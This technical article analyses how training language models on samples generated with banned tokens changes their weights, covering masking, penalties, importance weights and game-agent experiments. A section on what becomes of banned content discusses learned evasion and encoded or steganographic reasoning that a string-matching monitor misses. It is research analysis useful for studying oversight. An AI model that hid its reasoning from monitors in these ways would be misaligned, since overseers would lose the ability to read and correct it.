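# Training Language Models on Samples Generated with Banned Tokens: What the Model Learns and Whether It Learns to Evade the Ban

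## How banned tokens enter a model's training data

Constrained decoding means generating text with a language model while blocking some of the words or symbols it could write next. This changes the text but not the model. But developers also train models on text that models have written, and if some words were banned when that text was generated, the training data differ from what the model would have produced without the ban. The trained model might become less likely to use the banned words, or it might still tend to use them when the ban is lifted. It might also express the same content in other words, or in a code that a human reader cannot follow.

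Constrained decoding is often used to enforce a format. Software that uses a model's output often expects JSON (a standard notation for structured data) or a correctly written tool call, and a single missing brace can make the program fail (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026, *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*). Companies that sell access to models therefore offer a mode that blocks any token that would break the format. Other bans concern style. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) found that Google's Gemma 3 12B uses the name "Elara" in its fiction about 85,000 times as often as human writers do.

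Bans can also target a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, blocked words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which may lead the model to recheck an answer that is already right. DeepSeek objected that its R1-Zero model mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, expect customers or regulators to push developers to train away visible signs of harmful intent.

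### The mask

A language model writes text one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary of words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and single characters. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The sampler draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes scores for the next token.

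Suppose a model has just finished a line of algebra and three tokens could come next: "Wait" with probability 0.6, "So" with 0.3 and "Thus" with 0.1. A developer has banned "Wait". The sampler sets its logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero, and the softmax shares out the whole probability among the other two. "So" rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and "Thus" from 0.1 to 0.25. This operation is the mask. If p(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v, the mask replaces it with

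q(v) = p(v) / Z if v is allowed, and q(v) = 0 if v is banned,

where Z is the permitted mass, the total probability that the model gave to allowed tokens. Here Z is 0.4. "So" remains three times as likely as "Thus", because the mask divides both by the same number.

Z also measures how much the mask changes the model's distribution. Reddy and colleagues, who call Z the "feasible mass", show that the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the masked distribution from the original (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) is exactly log(1/Z). In the example, the divergence is 0.92. If the model had put 99% of its probability on allowed tokens, it would be only 0.01.

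When Z is small, the sampler has to pick from tokens the model ranked low. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a model whose most likely next words are "great" and "huge", neither of which the grammar permits. The most likely permitted word is "real", and the model goes on to write "real disaster" where a correct output would have been "major success".

### How samples change the weights

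In reinforcement learning, the model writes several complete outputs, called rollouts, for the same prompt, and a program or another model scores each one. DeepSeek drew 16 per question for R1. The training code then computes each rollout's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. For R1, DeepSeek also divided this difference by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative one. If a rollout that continued with "So" reached the right answer and most others failed, "So" becomes more likely at that point. "Wait" never occurs in a masked rollout, so its probability can change only as a by-product of changes to tokens that did occur.

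The simplest form of distillation needs no score. The developer trains a "student" model to assign higher probability to each successive token of text that a "teacher" model wrote. Teacher and student can be versions of the same model. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning samples from a partly trained version of R1 and used them for a further round of fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a later model for which the company trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then used them to generate the training data for the final model.

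Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* gives the usual definitions, in which on-policy training uses rollouts from the model being trained and off-policy training has the model imitate outputs from an external source. Distillation on a teacher's finished texts is therefore off-policy. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an on-policy variant in which the student writes its own text and the teacher's probability for each token serves as the reward.

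Masked rollouts fit neither definition neatly. They come from the model's own weights, but the distribution they are sampled from (the sampling policy) differs from the one the update trains (the trained policy). For example, "So" appears in 75% of the samples at a position where the trained policy gives it a probability of 30%. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) call this sampler mismatch in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, and ordinary sampling settings also produce it. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities exactly as a word ban does.

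A developer can remove the mismatch by storing the mask and applying it again when computing the update, so that the trained distribution is also 0.75 and 0.25. DeepSeek does this in V3.2 for top-p and top-k sampling, under the name Keep Sampling Mask. Tuccio and colleagues deliberately sample under a grammar mask but compute every probability used in training without it, because rescaling would hide that the sampler had reached a valid output through tokens to which the model gave low probability. Wang and colleagues surveyed training frameworks, technical reports and public recipes, and found that 7 of the 55 entries that disclosed a training sampler had an uncorrected mismatch. Their survey covers truncation and temperature settings, not word lists. Unlike top-k and top-p, which remove the least probable tokens, a word ban may well remove the most probable one.

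### Masking, penalising and discarding

A developer can enforce the same ban without a mask, by penalizing banned strings or by filtering the training data. With a penalty, the model generates text without restrictions, and the scoring program reduces the reward when a banned string appears. Skaf and colleagues trained models this way, with a reward equal to the task score minus a penalty for listed strings in the chain of thought. DeepSeek used a bonus instead to reduce language mixing in R1, adding the proportion of words in the target language to the reward. With filtering, the model also generates text without restrictions, but the developer discards any text that breaks the ban before training. DeepSeek filtered R1's fine-tuning data to remove chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks.

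These methods differ in what text the update uses. Under a penalty, the model in the example writes "Wait" six times out of ten, and the update directly lowers the word's probability whenever those rollouts score below average. Under a mask or a filter, no text containing "Wait" reaches the update. An experiment with penalties is therefore weak evidence about masks, even when the list of banned words is the same.

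Masking and discarding give the same probabilities for a single choice but can give different ones over a longer text. Discarding the six samples in ten that begin with "Wait" leaves "So" and "Thus" in a ratio of three to one, as masking does. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives a small example of the difference. A model writes three binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, under the rule that exactly one digit must be 1. Discarding invalid strings leaves 001, 010 and 100 with probability 1/3 each. Masking gives 100 a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each, because the first digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a string that starts with 1 can only be 100.

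In general, this happens because discarding multiplies the probability of every legal text by the same factor, while masking divides each text's probability by the product of the Z values along its path. *AdapTrack* (2025) derives the resulting distortion for any pair of valid texts. If Z is 0.4 at one point in a text and 1 everywhere else, masking makes that text 2.5 times as likely. If Z is 1 throughout, the text's probability doesn't change.

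*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates the difference with a ban on the word "malaria". If a developer discards every text that contains the word, sentences about mosquitoes raising the risk of something also become rarer, since many of them would have ended in "malaria". A mask leaves the lead-in as common as before and changes only the ending. Masked training data should therefore contain more passages that lead up to the banned word and then use a different one. Discarding avoids this but can leave very few texts. If the model faced the choice from the example ten times in one text, with the same odds each time, about one text in 10,000 would survive the filter.

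### Banning a token and banning a word

The mask blocks tokens, but the developer usually wants to ban words, and a word seldom corresponds to exactly one token. A word is also encoded differently when a space precedes it. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) tests a ban on a list of offensive words and therefore adds a space-prefixed variant of each. The combined list contains 871 tokens, some of which are objectionable only next to certain others.

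A word can also be split into tokens in several ways. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, give the example of " cat", which may be one token, a space followed by "cat", or " c" followed by "at". The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. A tokeniser always produces the same split, and models ordinarily write that one too, so banning the usual token blocks most occurrences of a word but leaves the other splits available. Models can also read these other splits. Zheng and colleagues fed randomly split text to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which kept 93.4% of its usual performance across 20 benchmarks. A model that spelled out a banned word in unusual pieces could therefore probably still use that word later in the same text.

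A sampler can also make the opposite mistake and block too much. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which may split into the tokens "cat" and "atonic". A sampler that bans the first token also bans every other word that starts with it. When the researchers banned 8,000 overused patterns this way, another model's grade for the quality of Gemma's writing fell to 28 out of 100.

Yu and colleagues block only the last token of a banned word. If "Alternatively" consists of three tokens, the sampler permits the first two and masks the third. This keeps other words that start with the same tokens available, but the model can begin the banned word and be unable to finish it. A string ban takes effect only after the whole word or phrase has appeared. Paech and colleagues' sampler then goes back to the first token of the phrase, lowers that token's probability and samples again. It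 suppressed all the listed patterns without hurting the writing, but cut generation speed by 69% to 96%. With this method, the formula for q no longer describes the sampling policy exactly, because "cat" loses probability only when "atonic" has followed it.

Some bans deliberately cover more than a single word. *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of models playing the party game Taboo, tests a mask on every token that matches the stem of a forbidden word. This rules out inflected and derived forms, so the model has to use synonyms or roundabout descriptions. The mask sometimes blocks harmless words with the same root, and the study's alternative is again to backtrack once a complete word has appeared.

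### What can become of the banned content

After training, the developer can remove the mask and check the probability of "Wait" at the same point in the same text. If it has dropped from 0.6 to nearly zero, the preference has disappeared. If it is still about 0.6, the preference remains, and the developer has to keep the mask on to enforce the ban.

A model that now gives "Wait" a low probability may still write the second thoughts that the word used to introduce, starting them with "Hold on" instead. Substitution means expressing the banned content in other readable words, spellings or symbols, and models do it under a mask without any training. It is often what the developer wanted. For example, a ban on "Elara" has worked if the model gives the heroine another name. Learned evasion is a narrower term for a change, caused by training, that satisfies the literal ban while keeping the content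 or behaviour the developer meant to remove. For example, a model that used to write about cheating on a test may still cheat after training but describe it differently. To show that training caused the change, an experimenter has to know what the untrained model would have written under the same mask.

The remaining possibility is that the model puts the content into a code, for which the literature has no settled terms. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, distinguish encoded reasoning from steganographic reasoning. In encoded reasoning, the model works through a problem in symbols whose meaning a reader cannot see at once, and does not try to make the text look innocent. In steganographic reasoning, it works through the problem inside text that appears to be about something else, for instance by using the placement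 of line breaks in an ordinary answer to record the running total of a hidden sum. Both differ from steganographic messaging, where the model hides information it already has and computes nothing with it.

Skaf and colleagues use the word "steganographic" more broadly. They apply it to a chain of thought when a given monitor fails to detect the reasoning and the reasoning is load-bearing, meaning the model uses its particular tokens to reach the answer. Their monitor only searches for listed strings, so writing "times" in place of a banned multiplication sign can count as steganographic, although any reader would understand it. Under Schulz and colleagues' definitions, this plain substitution is neither encoded nor steganographic reasoning. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023) earlier used "encoded reasoning" for steps hidden in the choice between equally good phrasings,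 which Schulz and colleagues would class as steganographic.

Under either vocabulary, the load-bearing condition, that the model uses the symbols to reach its answer, is worth keeping because an experimenter can test it. The experimenter changes the suspicious symbols partway through the text and lets the model continue. If the answer changes too, the model was using the symbols; otherwise it didn't need them, however strange they look.

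## What the training update does with a masked sample

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raise or lower the log-probability of tokens in the training text. In the running example, the model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.6, "So" 0.3 and "Thus" 0.1. If a sample continues with "So", the gradient of log p("So") with respect to the logit of "So" is 1 − 0.3 = +0.7. For every other token, the gradient is minus that token's probability, so it is −0.6 for "Wait" and −0.1 for "Thus". If the sample continues with "Thus" instead, the gradient is +0.9 for "Thus", −0.6 for "Wait" and −0.3 for "So". Raising the log-probability of either token therefore pushes down the logit of "Wait" with the same gradient of −0.6, because the probabilities must sum to one.

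No published study works through this example, so the figures below are calculated from the standard formulas, treating each logit as separately adjustable. In a real model, all logits depend on the same weights, so an update at one position also shifts probabilities elsewhere.

### Copying masked text

Under the mask, 75% of samples continue with "So" and 25% with "Thus". The average gradient over these samples is −0.6 for "Wait", +0.45 for "So" and +0.15 for "Thus". In general, the average push on a token's logit is the token's probability under the sampling policy minus its probability under the trained policy, or q − p. One step of size 1 would cut the probability of "Wait" from 0.6 to 0.36. The average push reaches zero only when the model, with no mask, writes "So" 75% of the time and "Thus" 25%. Fine-tuning on masked text therefore teaches the model both the ban at this position and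 the proportions of the substitutes.

In the text leading up to the ban, the average push is zero wherever the model gives banned tokens no probability, because Z is 1 and q equals p. A model trained on its own masked text should therefore write text that leads up to a "Wait" as often as before, and then write "So". If a different model wrote the text, q is that model's masked distribution, but the push on "Wait" is still minus the student's own probability for it.

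All this assumes that the training code computes the student's probabilities without the mask. If the code masks the student too, the loss uses log q(a) instead of log p(a). *Taming the Tail* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient of such a masked log-probability equals the ordinary gradient minus its average over the permitted tokens. In the example, the average push becomes q − q, which is zero for all three tokens. A model fine-tuned this way on its own masked text learns nothing at this position, and "Wait" returns to 0.6 when the developer lifts the mask. Training on the same text can therefore remove the preference or leave it intact, depending on whether the loss masks the student.

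### Scoring masked text

In reinforcement learning, the update also multiplies each sample's gradient by its advantage. Suppose a rollout earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and rollouts are correct 80% of the time when they continue with "So" and 40% when they continue with "Thus". Under the mask, the average reward from this position is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

Write A(v) for the average advantage of rollouts that continue with v, and Ā for the average over all rollouts that reach the position. With an unmasked loss, the expected push on the logit of v is

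q(v) A(v) − p(v) Ā.

For a banned token, q(v) is zero, so the push is −p(v) Ā. With a masked loss, the push is q(v) (A(v) − Ā), which is always zero for a banned token. The table gives the results for three values of the baseline, the reward the training code subtracts to compute the advantage.

| Baseline | Average advantage here | Unmasked loss: "Wait", "So", "Thus" | Masked loss: "Wait", "So", "Thus" |
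|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0, +0.075, −0.075 | 0, +0.075, −0.075 |
| 0.9 | −0.2 | +0.12, −0.015, −0.105 | 0, +0.075, −0.075 |
| 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.12, +0.165, −0.045 | 0, +0.075, −0.075 |

When the average advantage Ā is zero, the two losses agree and neither pushes "Wait" up or down. This is true at the first token of an answer, because every rollout for a prompt starts from the same text and the advantages in a group sum to zero (if the loss doesn't reweight rollouts by length). Once rollouts diverge, Ā can be nonzero, because it averages only the rollouts that reached a given position, while the baseline is still the average for the whole prompt.

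In the second row, rollouts that reach this position do worse than those that avoid it, perhaps because the model needs to recheck its work here and can't generate "Wait". Their advantages are negative on average, so the unmasked loss raises the logit of "Wait" by 0.12. No rollout sampled "Wait", so the update contains no evidence that it would have helped. Its logit rises only because the alternatives did badly. In the third row, the masked rollouts do better than the baseline and the logit of "Wait" falls. An unmasked loss should therefore strengthen a banned token where the ban reduces reward and weaken it where the ban is harmless. The first effect reinforces itself, since a more probable "Wait" means a smaller Z and a sampling policy further from the trained one.

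The probability of a banned token can change even when the update to its logit is zero. With the masked loss, any increase in the logit of "So" is matched by an equal decrease in the logit of "Thus". By the time "So" makes up 99% of masked samples, the unmasked probability of "Wait" has dropped from 0.6 to 0.26, though its logit never changed. If "Thus" had been the better continuation, the probability of "Wait" would first have risen to about 0.63, as "So" and "Thus" became equally likely, and then fallen to the same 0.26. A modest decline in a banned word's probability after training therefore doesn't prove that the model learned anything about the word.

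### Importance weights and the reward of a banned token

The standard correction for training on text from another distribution is to multiply each sample by its importance weight, p/q. Under a mask, q is p/Z for every permitted token, where Z is the total probability p gives to permitted tokens. The weight is therefore Z for all of them, which here means 0.4 for both "So" and "Thus". At a single position, the weight only shrinks the update. It matters more across positions, where Z can differ, and most across whole rollouts.

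*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) compares two ways of applying the correction. Sequence-level weighting multiplies the ratios for all tokens of a rollout into one weight. Under a mask, that weight is the product of the Z values, which shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If Z is 0.99 at each of 1,000 steps, the weight is about 0.00004. If Z is 0.999 at each step, the weight is about 0.37, or roughly 8,500 times as much. A few rollouts can then dominate the batch, and Han and Hu warn that the variance of the gradient can become enormous.

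Token-level weighting gives each token its own ratio, so the weights in the same rollout would stay at 0.99, but it also changes the training objective. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), which presents a reinforcement learning method for language-model agents, explains that token weights correct the choice at each stored history, while the histories themselves still come from the sampling policy, so texts that the mask made too common remain too common.

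Sequence-level weights do correct that distortion. In the earlier example with three binary digits, the mask made 100 twice as common as 010 or 001. The unmasked model gives every string a probability of 1/8, so the weight is 1/4 for 100 and 1/2 for the other two. Frequency times weight is 1/8 for all three, so they count equally, as they would with discarding.

Neither version can recover the outputs that the mask blocked. Importance weighting is unbiased only if the sampling policy gives some probability to everything the trained policy might write. Han and Hu state this condition explicitly, and every ban violates it. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, studied this problem in systems that choose one action and see only its reward, such as a recommender that never shows part of its catalogue. They prove that the weighted estimate of a policy's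 reward is too low by exactly the reward the policy would have earned from the missing actions, and that the expected average weight is one minus the probability the policy puts on those actions. In the "Wait" example, the expected average weight is 0.4.

The update is the same as if the model had sampled without a mask and every output with "Wait" had earned exactly the baseline reward, or zero if the training code subtracts no baseline. After weighting, each permitted token a contributes p(a) (R(a) − b) times its gradient, where R(a) is its reward and b the baseline. The full gradient for the unmasked model has the same terms plus one for "Wait", p("Wait") (R("Wait") − b). Leaving that term out is equivalent to setting R("Wait") equal to b.

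Suppose "Wait" would have led to the right answer 90% of the time. The unmasked model would then succeed 82% of the time from this position, and ordinary training would push the logit of "Wait" up by 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.82) = 0.048. Weighted training on masked rollouts with no baseline pushes it down by 0.168, as if every rollout with "Wait" had failed. With a baseline of 0.7, the push is zero. At a single position, the unweighted update is the weighted update divided by Z, so leaving out the weights doesn't avoid the problem.

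Han and Hu show that, without a mask, subtracting any constant baseline from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the weighted log-probability gradients average to zero. With a mask, they average to the gradient of Z, so a positive baseline pushes the permitted mass down and a negative one pushes it up.

The reward scale therefore starts to matter. If a developer scores right answers 1 and wrong ones 0 and subtracts nothing from the scores, banned outputs count as wrong answers. If the developer scores them 0 and −1 instead, banned outputs count as right, and a model that writes only banned outputs gets the highest estimated reward. Sachdeva and colleagues saw this effect in experiments on image classification and credit-card fraud data, in which they removed every action with a probability below 0.01. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 made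 the plain weighted method perform much worse.

They also tested masking the trained policy with the same formula that defines q. This removes the bias, but it did poorly in their experiments, and they conjecture that the best action was often among those removed. Limiting the total probability that the learned policy can put on missing actions worked better. They enforced this limit by adding a constant to every reward, which acts like a baseline. A common baseline for language models is the group's average reward, which makes banned outputs count as average for that prompt. This is fairly neutral, though few developers who add a word ban to their sampler will have chosen it deliberately.

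### Clipping and truncating the weights

Training code rarely uses raw importance weights. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used, compute the ratio r of each token's current probability to its probability when the rollout was made. They maximise the smaller of r × A and clip(r) × A, where clip(r) limits the ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. The effect of a ban depends on which probability the code records at sampling time.

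If the code records the unmasked probability, r starts at 1 and the loss does not account for the mask. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives the resulting error for ordinary sampling settings. The update in effect weights each rollout by an extra factor, equal to its probability under the actual sampler divided by its probability under the model. A mask contributes 1/Z to this factor at each step, which is 2.5 for the word sampled when "Wait" is blocked.

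If the code records the masked probability and compares it with an unmasked current one, r starts at 0.4, far below the clipping range. A successful rollout has a positive advantage, so 0.4 × A is the smaller term and the gradient passes through. A failed rollout has a negative advantage, so the smaller term is 0.8 × A, which is constant and contributes no gradient at this position. With a baseline of 0.7, the expected pushes are about −0.050 for "Wait", +0.047 for "So" and +0.004 for "Thus". "Wait" falls although the average advantage is zero, and "Thus" rises slightly although it does worse than average. Successful and failed rollouts are treated differently in this way until the ratio rises back above 0.8. A developer could mistake the result for evidence that the model had learned to do without "Wait".

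Truncated importance sampling caps the importance weight and multiplies the loss by it. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* introduced it for a mismatch caused by software rather than by banned tokens. Developers usually generate rollouts with fast inference software and compute gradients with slower, more precise training software, and the two give noticeably different probabilities for the same model weights. Truncated importance sampling improved training at standard precision and preserved performance when the rollouts came from a faster 8-bit version of the model. Olmo 3 was also trained with it, according to Raschka's *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*.

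A cap of 1 or more does not change the weights that a word ban alone produces, because those weights equal Z, which never exceeds 1. A floor of 0.8 would raise the weight of 0.4 and double the update at this position relative to the others. Killian (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that raising small weights this way reduced accuracy on held-out problems, although the small weights there came from numerical differences between the two programs, not from a ban.

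Other methods exclude tokens or whole samples from the update. Ant Group (2026) describes IcePop, which includes a token in the update only if the ratio between its training and inference probabilities lies within an acceptance region. If a ratio of 0.4 falls outside that region, the model isn't trained on the words forced by blocking "Wait". Li and colleagues discard a whole rollout if any token has a ratio below 0.0001.

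Training can collapse when the sampler and the training software assign very different probabilities to even a single token. *LongCat-Next* (2026) traced collapses in a multimodal model's reinforcement learning to a few tokens, sometimes only one in a sequence, to which the sampler gave a probability above 0.4 and the training software as little as 0.01. Truncated importance sampling and a related correction delayed the collapse by only a few training steps, but strict filtering of the affected data prevented it. Those gaps were unintended numerical errors, whereas banning a strongly preferred token creates similar gaps deliberately. If the allowed tokens have a total probability of Z = 0.02 before the ban, a token with a probability of 0.01 is sampled half the time after it.

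### Putting the mask on both sides

A developer can avoid these problems by applying the same mask to both probabilities in the ratio, which then starts at 1. *DeepSeek-V3.2* presents its sampling mask as a fix for a mismatch between the "action spaces" of the old policy, which wrote the rollouts, and the current one. Raschka describes the stored mask as being used in both the main loss and the KL term, a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference version of itself. If both distributions in the KL term are masked, the term compares only permitted tokens and doesn't pull a banned token back towards its old probability.

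DeepSeek describes reusing the sampling mask in training only for top-p and top-k sampling. The same code could store a word ban, but the effect would differ. Top-p sampling removes different tokens at each step, so a token that one mask excludes can appear in another rollout. A word on a fixed ban list never appears, and if the mask applies during both sampling and training, the word's logit gets no direct gradient. The model's preference for "Wait" would then survive training, apart from the side effects of changes to other tokens, and the developer would have to keep the mask on to suppress the word.

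Li and colleagues built such a mask, called dynamic vocabulary pruning, to make training more stable. It removes every token whose probability is less than about two millionths of the most likely token's. They prove that numerical differences between the inference and training software can distort the log-probability of a token with probability p by at most an amount proportional to 1 − p, so the worst errors fall on rare tokens. When the sampler draws a rare token, it has usually overestimated that token's probability. These errors add up over a long text.

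They tested the method by training Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and up to 16,384 tokens per answer. Without any correction, training collapsed early. Truncated importance sampling still left a large gap between the two programs' probabilities and gave mediocre scores. With pruning, the gap remained stable. Combining pruning with another correction that filters samples by their weights gave the best result, 26.55% above the highest score of uncorrected training on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition.

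The experiment shows that a model can learn well when the same mask is applied in both sampling and training. It provides little evidence about the harm from banning a common word, because pruning keeps Z very close to 1 in nearly all contexts. Li and colleagues bound the difference between the masked and unmasked objectives by the maximum reward times the length of the text times 1 − Z, using the lowest value of Z. If Z is 0.4 and the maximum reward is 1, the bound exceeds 1 by the second token, so it no longer guarantees anything.

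Systems with stricter rules about valid output use the same approach. VUI Labs' text-to-speech models write sound as tokens from a limited set. According to the *Luna-TTS Family Technical Report* (2026), the company computes each ratio after applying the decoder's validity constraints and sampling settings, both when the model generates speech and when the training code recomputes the probabilities. The report explains that ratios from the untransformed distribution may not match the distribution that produced the tokens. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) trains a dialogue model that picks a strategy from a fixed list and then writes a reply. It scores the strategy over only the permitted labels, under both the old and the new policy, and the reply over the full vocabulary. Tuccio and colleagues are an exception, who sample under a grammar but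 deliberately leave the mask out of the loss.

### Which substitutes training favours

Under a mask, every rollout complies with the ban, so the training code compares only compliant rollouts and can't reward one for avoiding "Wait". One substitute for the word can score higher than another only by earning more reward on the task. With a penalty, by contrast, a rollout that avoids the listed word scores higher than an otherwise identical one that uses it, which rewards any rewording that isn't on the list.

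That still leaves room for workarounds. Suppose that rechecking helps and that the model has a fourth option, "Hold on", with a probability of 0.02 taken from the probability of "So". Rollouts that recheck, whether after "Wait" or "Hold on", succeed 90% of the time, and all others succeed 70% of the time. Without a mask, most rollouts recheck, so the average is 82.4% and "Hold on" gets a push of 0.02 × (0.9 − 0.824) ≈ 0.0015. The mask raises the probability of "Hold on" to 0.05 and lowers the average to 71%, so the push becomes 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.71) = 0.0095, about six times as strong. The push grows both because "Hold on" is sampled more often and because removing "Wait", which also led to rechecking, lowers the average that "Hold on" is compared with.

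If the banned content does not increase the reward, training creates no pressure to work around the ban. A story usually scores the same whether the heroine is called Elara or Miriam, so how often the model uses each name should change only by chance or as a side effect of other updates. A developer who bans a verbal habit therefore has less reason to expect a workaround than one who bans the words for a calculation that the model needs.

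*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) states the general principle with the Price equation, an identity from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait's average value to the trait's covariance with reproductive success. In reinforcement learning, reward takes the place of reproductive success. In a toy experiment, a small policy chose among a fixed set of actions whose hidden quality determined the reward. The actions also had a trait that correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A trait that no action displayed could not become more or less common, however well it would have correlated with the reward.

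Both results apply to masked rollouts. A phrase such as "Hold on" could spread because it occurs in careful solutions, even if it doesn't contribute to them. A code can't spread until it has appeared in some rollout. With 16 rollouts per question, a code that the masked model writes once in a million rollouts would appear about once in 62,500 questions. It would also have to help with the task then, which an improvised code rarely would.

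Readable substitutes start out much more common, so by this arithmetic they should spread first. But the mask does not specifically reward readable text. If the developer also bans "Hold on", then "Let me check" or some odd spelling gains the advantage, and each further ban favours a rarer substitute. The prediction fails if a coded substitute is already common in the model's output, or if another part of the reward, such as a length penalty, favours terse symbols over sentences.

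Full sequence-level weighting would slow this selection. Z is small at a position where a rollout needs a substitute, which reduces the weight of the whole rollout. Two positions with Z at 0.4 reduce it to 0.16. Code that applies the mask to both sides, as DeepSeek's does for truncation, doesn't reduce the weight this way, so it doesn't slow the selection.

Training can also steer the model away from positions where the ban lowers its success rate. Suppose that earlier in the solution the model chooses with equal probability between a full calculation, which leads to the original three-token choice between "Wait", "So" and "Thus", and a shortcut that succeeds 76% of the time. Without a mask, the full calculation succeeds 82% of the time, so training favours it. Under the mask, it succeeds only 70% of the time, so training favours the shortcut. The ban doesn't affect the sampling of this earlier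 choice, so its importance weight is 1 and the update is the same with or without the mask in the loss. Masking yields a valid policy gradient for the masked policy (the proof is in the next section), and a model that always runs under the mask is better off with the shortcut. But a developer who later lifts the mask may find "Wait" still at 0.6 after a full calculation and conclude that training changed nothing, even though the model has almost stopped writing full calculations.

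## Proofs and small experiments on agents whose actions are blocked

Developers of game-playing agents have masked actions for years, because most of the moves an agent's network can output are illegal at any given moment. These agents are small enough to train many times, with and without a mask. An experimenter can also remove the mask after training and count the illegal moves the agent makes.

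### Masking in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón (*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, 2020) used µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent controls a base and a worker. It earns one point when the worker harvests a resource and another when the worker returns it to the base, and a game lasts at most 200 steps. Each action has eight parts, including which square's unit to command, what that unit should do and which square to attack. Usually only two squares hold a unit that the agent can command, so a randomly chosen square is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map and 0.3% of the time on a 24×24 map. The mask covers only the choice of unit and target, so the agent can still make other mistakes, such as sending the worker in an impossible direction.

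They trained agents with PPO for 500,000 steps and compared four ways of handling invalid actions. In proper masking, the code applies the mask when sampling actions and when computing the update. In "naive" masking, it applies the mask only when sampling, so the update uses the unmasked probabilities. In the penalty condition, there is no mask, and each invalid action carries a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point. In the fourth condition, they tested the properly masked agents without the mask. The table gives the average score over four runs, using the best of the four penalty sizes on each map for the penalty condition.

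| Condition | 4×4 | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper masking | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Proper masking, mask removed for the test | 33.5 | 25.9 | 17.3 | 17.4 |
| Naive masking | 59.6 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| Penalty (best size) | 40.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Huang and Ontañón also prove that proper masking gives a valid policy gradient for the masked policy. The mask leaves the logits of valid actions unchanged and replaces those of invalid actions with a large negative constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are differentiable in the network's weights, and the standard policy gradient theorem applies. Training therefore improves how the agent plays under the mask, but the proof does not cover how it plays without the mask.

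When the mask was removed, agents on the 24×24 map tried to command an invalid square in about 150 of their 200 moves. They still chose a valid unit about a quarter of the time, which is much better than chance. The masked logits had received no direct gradient, so this preference for valid units probably formed as a side effect of changes to the valid logits, as in the "Wait" example.

The penalty worked on the smallest map, where a deduction of 0.01 produced a score of 40, compared with 33.5 for agents trained with a mask and then run without it. It failed on all the larger maps. Agents penalized 0.01 or 0.1 per invalid action almost never chose an invalid unit there, but they harvested next to nothing. Agents with no penalty wasted nearly every move.

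Naive masking corresponds to training on masked rollouts with an unmasked loss. It scored about as well as proper masking, and on the 4×4 map the agent crossed to the other side to harvest more resources. But it took 49% of training to reach a score of 40 on the largest map, against 18% for proper masking, and the policy changed far more between updates than in any other condition. The likely cause is that the permitted mass, Z, is tiny. At the start of training on the 24×24 map, the sampler picks each valid unit half the time, while the unmasked network gives each a probability of 1/576. The update therefore shifts the logits as if every sampled move were very rare. A word ban should have a milder effect because Z is close to 1 at most positions in a text.

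Huang and Ontañón removed the mask only from properly masked agents. Removing it from naively masked agents too would have shown whether an unmasked loss teaches an agent to avoid blocked actions on its own. The arithmetic of the "Wait" example suggests that it would when masked rollouts score above the baseline, but that it would make blocked actions more likely when the rollouts score below it.

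### How training without a mask loses useful actions

In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) partly explain why unmasked training fails. Some actions are invalid almost everywhere but essential in a few places. Suppose an agent has to walk along a corridor and then take a staircase down. In the corridor, "descend" does nothing, so each update there lowers its probability in favour of "right". The network uses the same weights at the staircase, so "descend" becomes improbable there too, before the agent ever reaches it.

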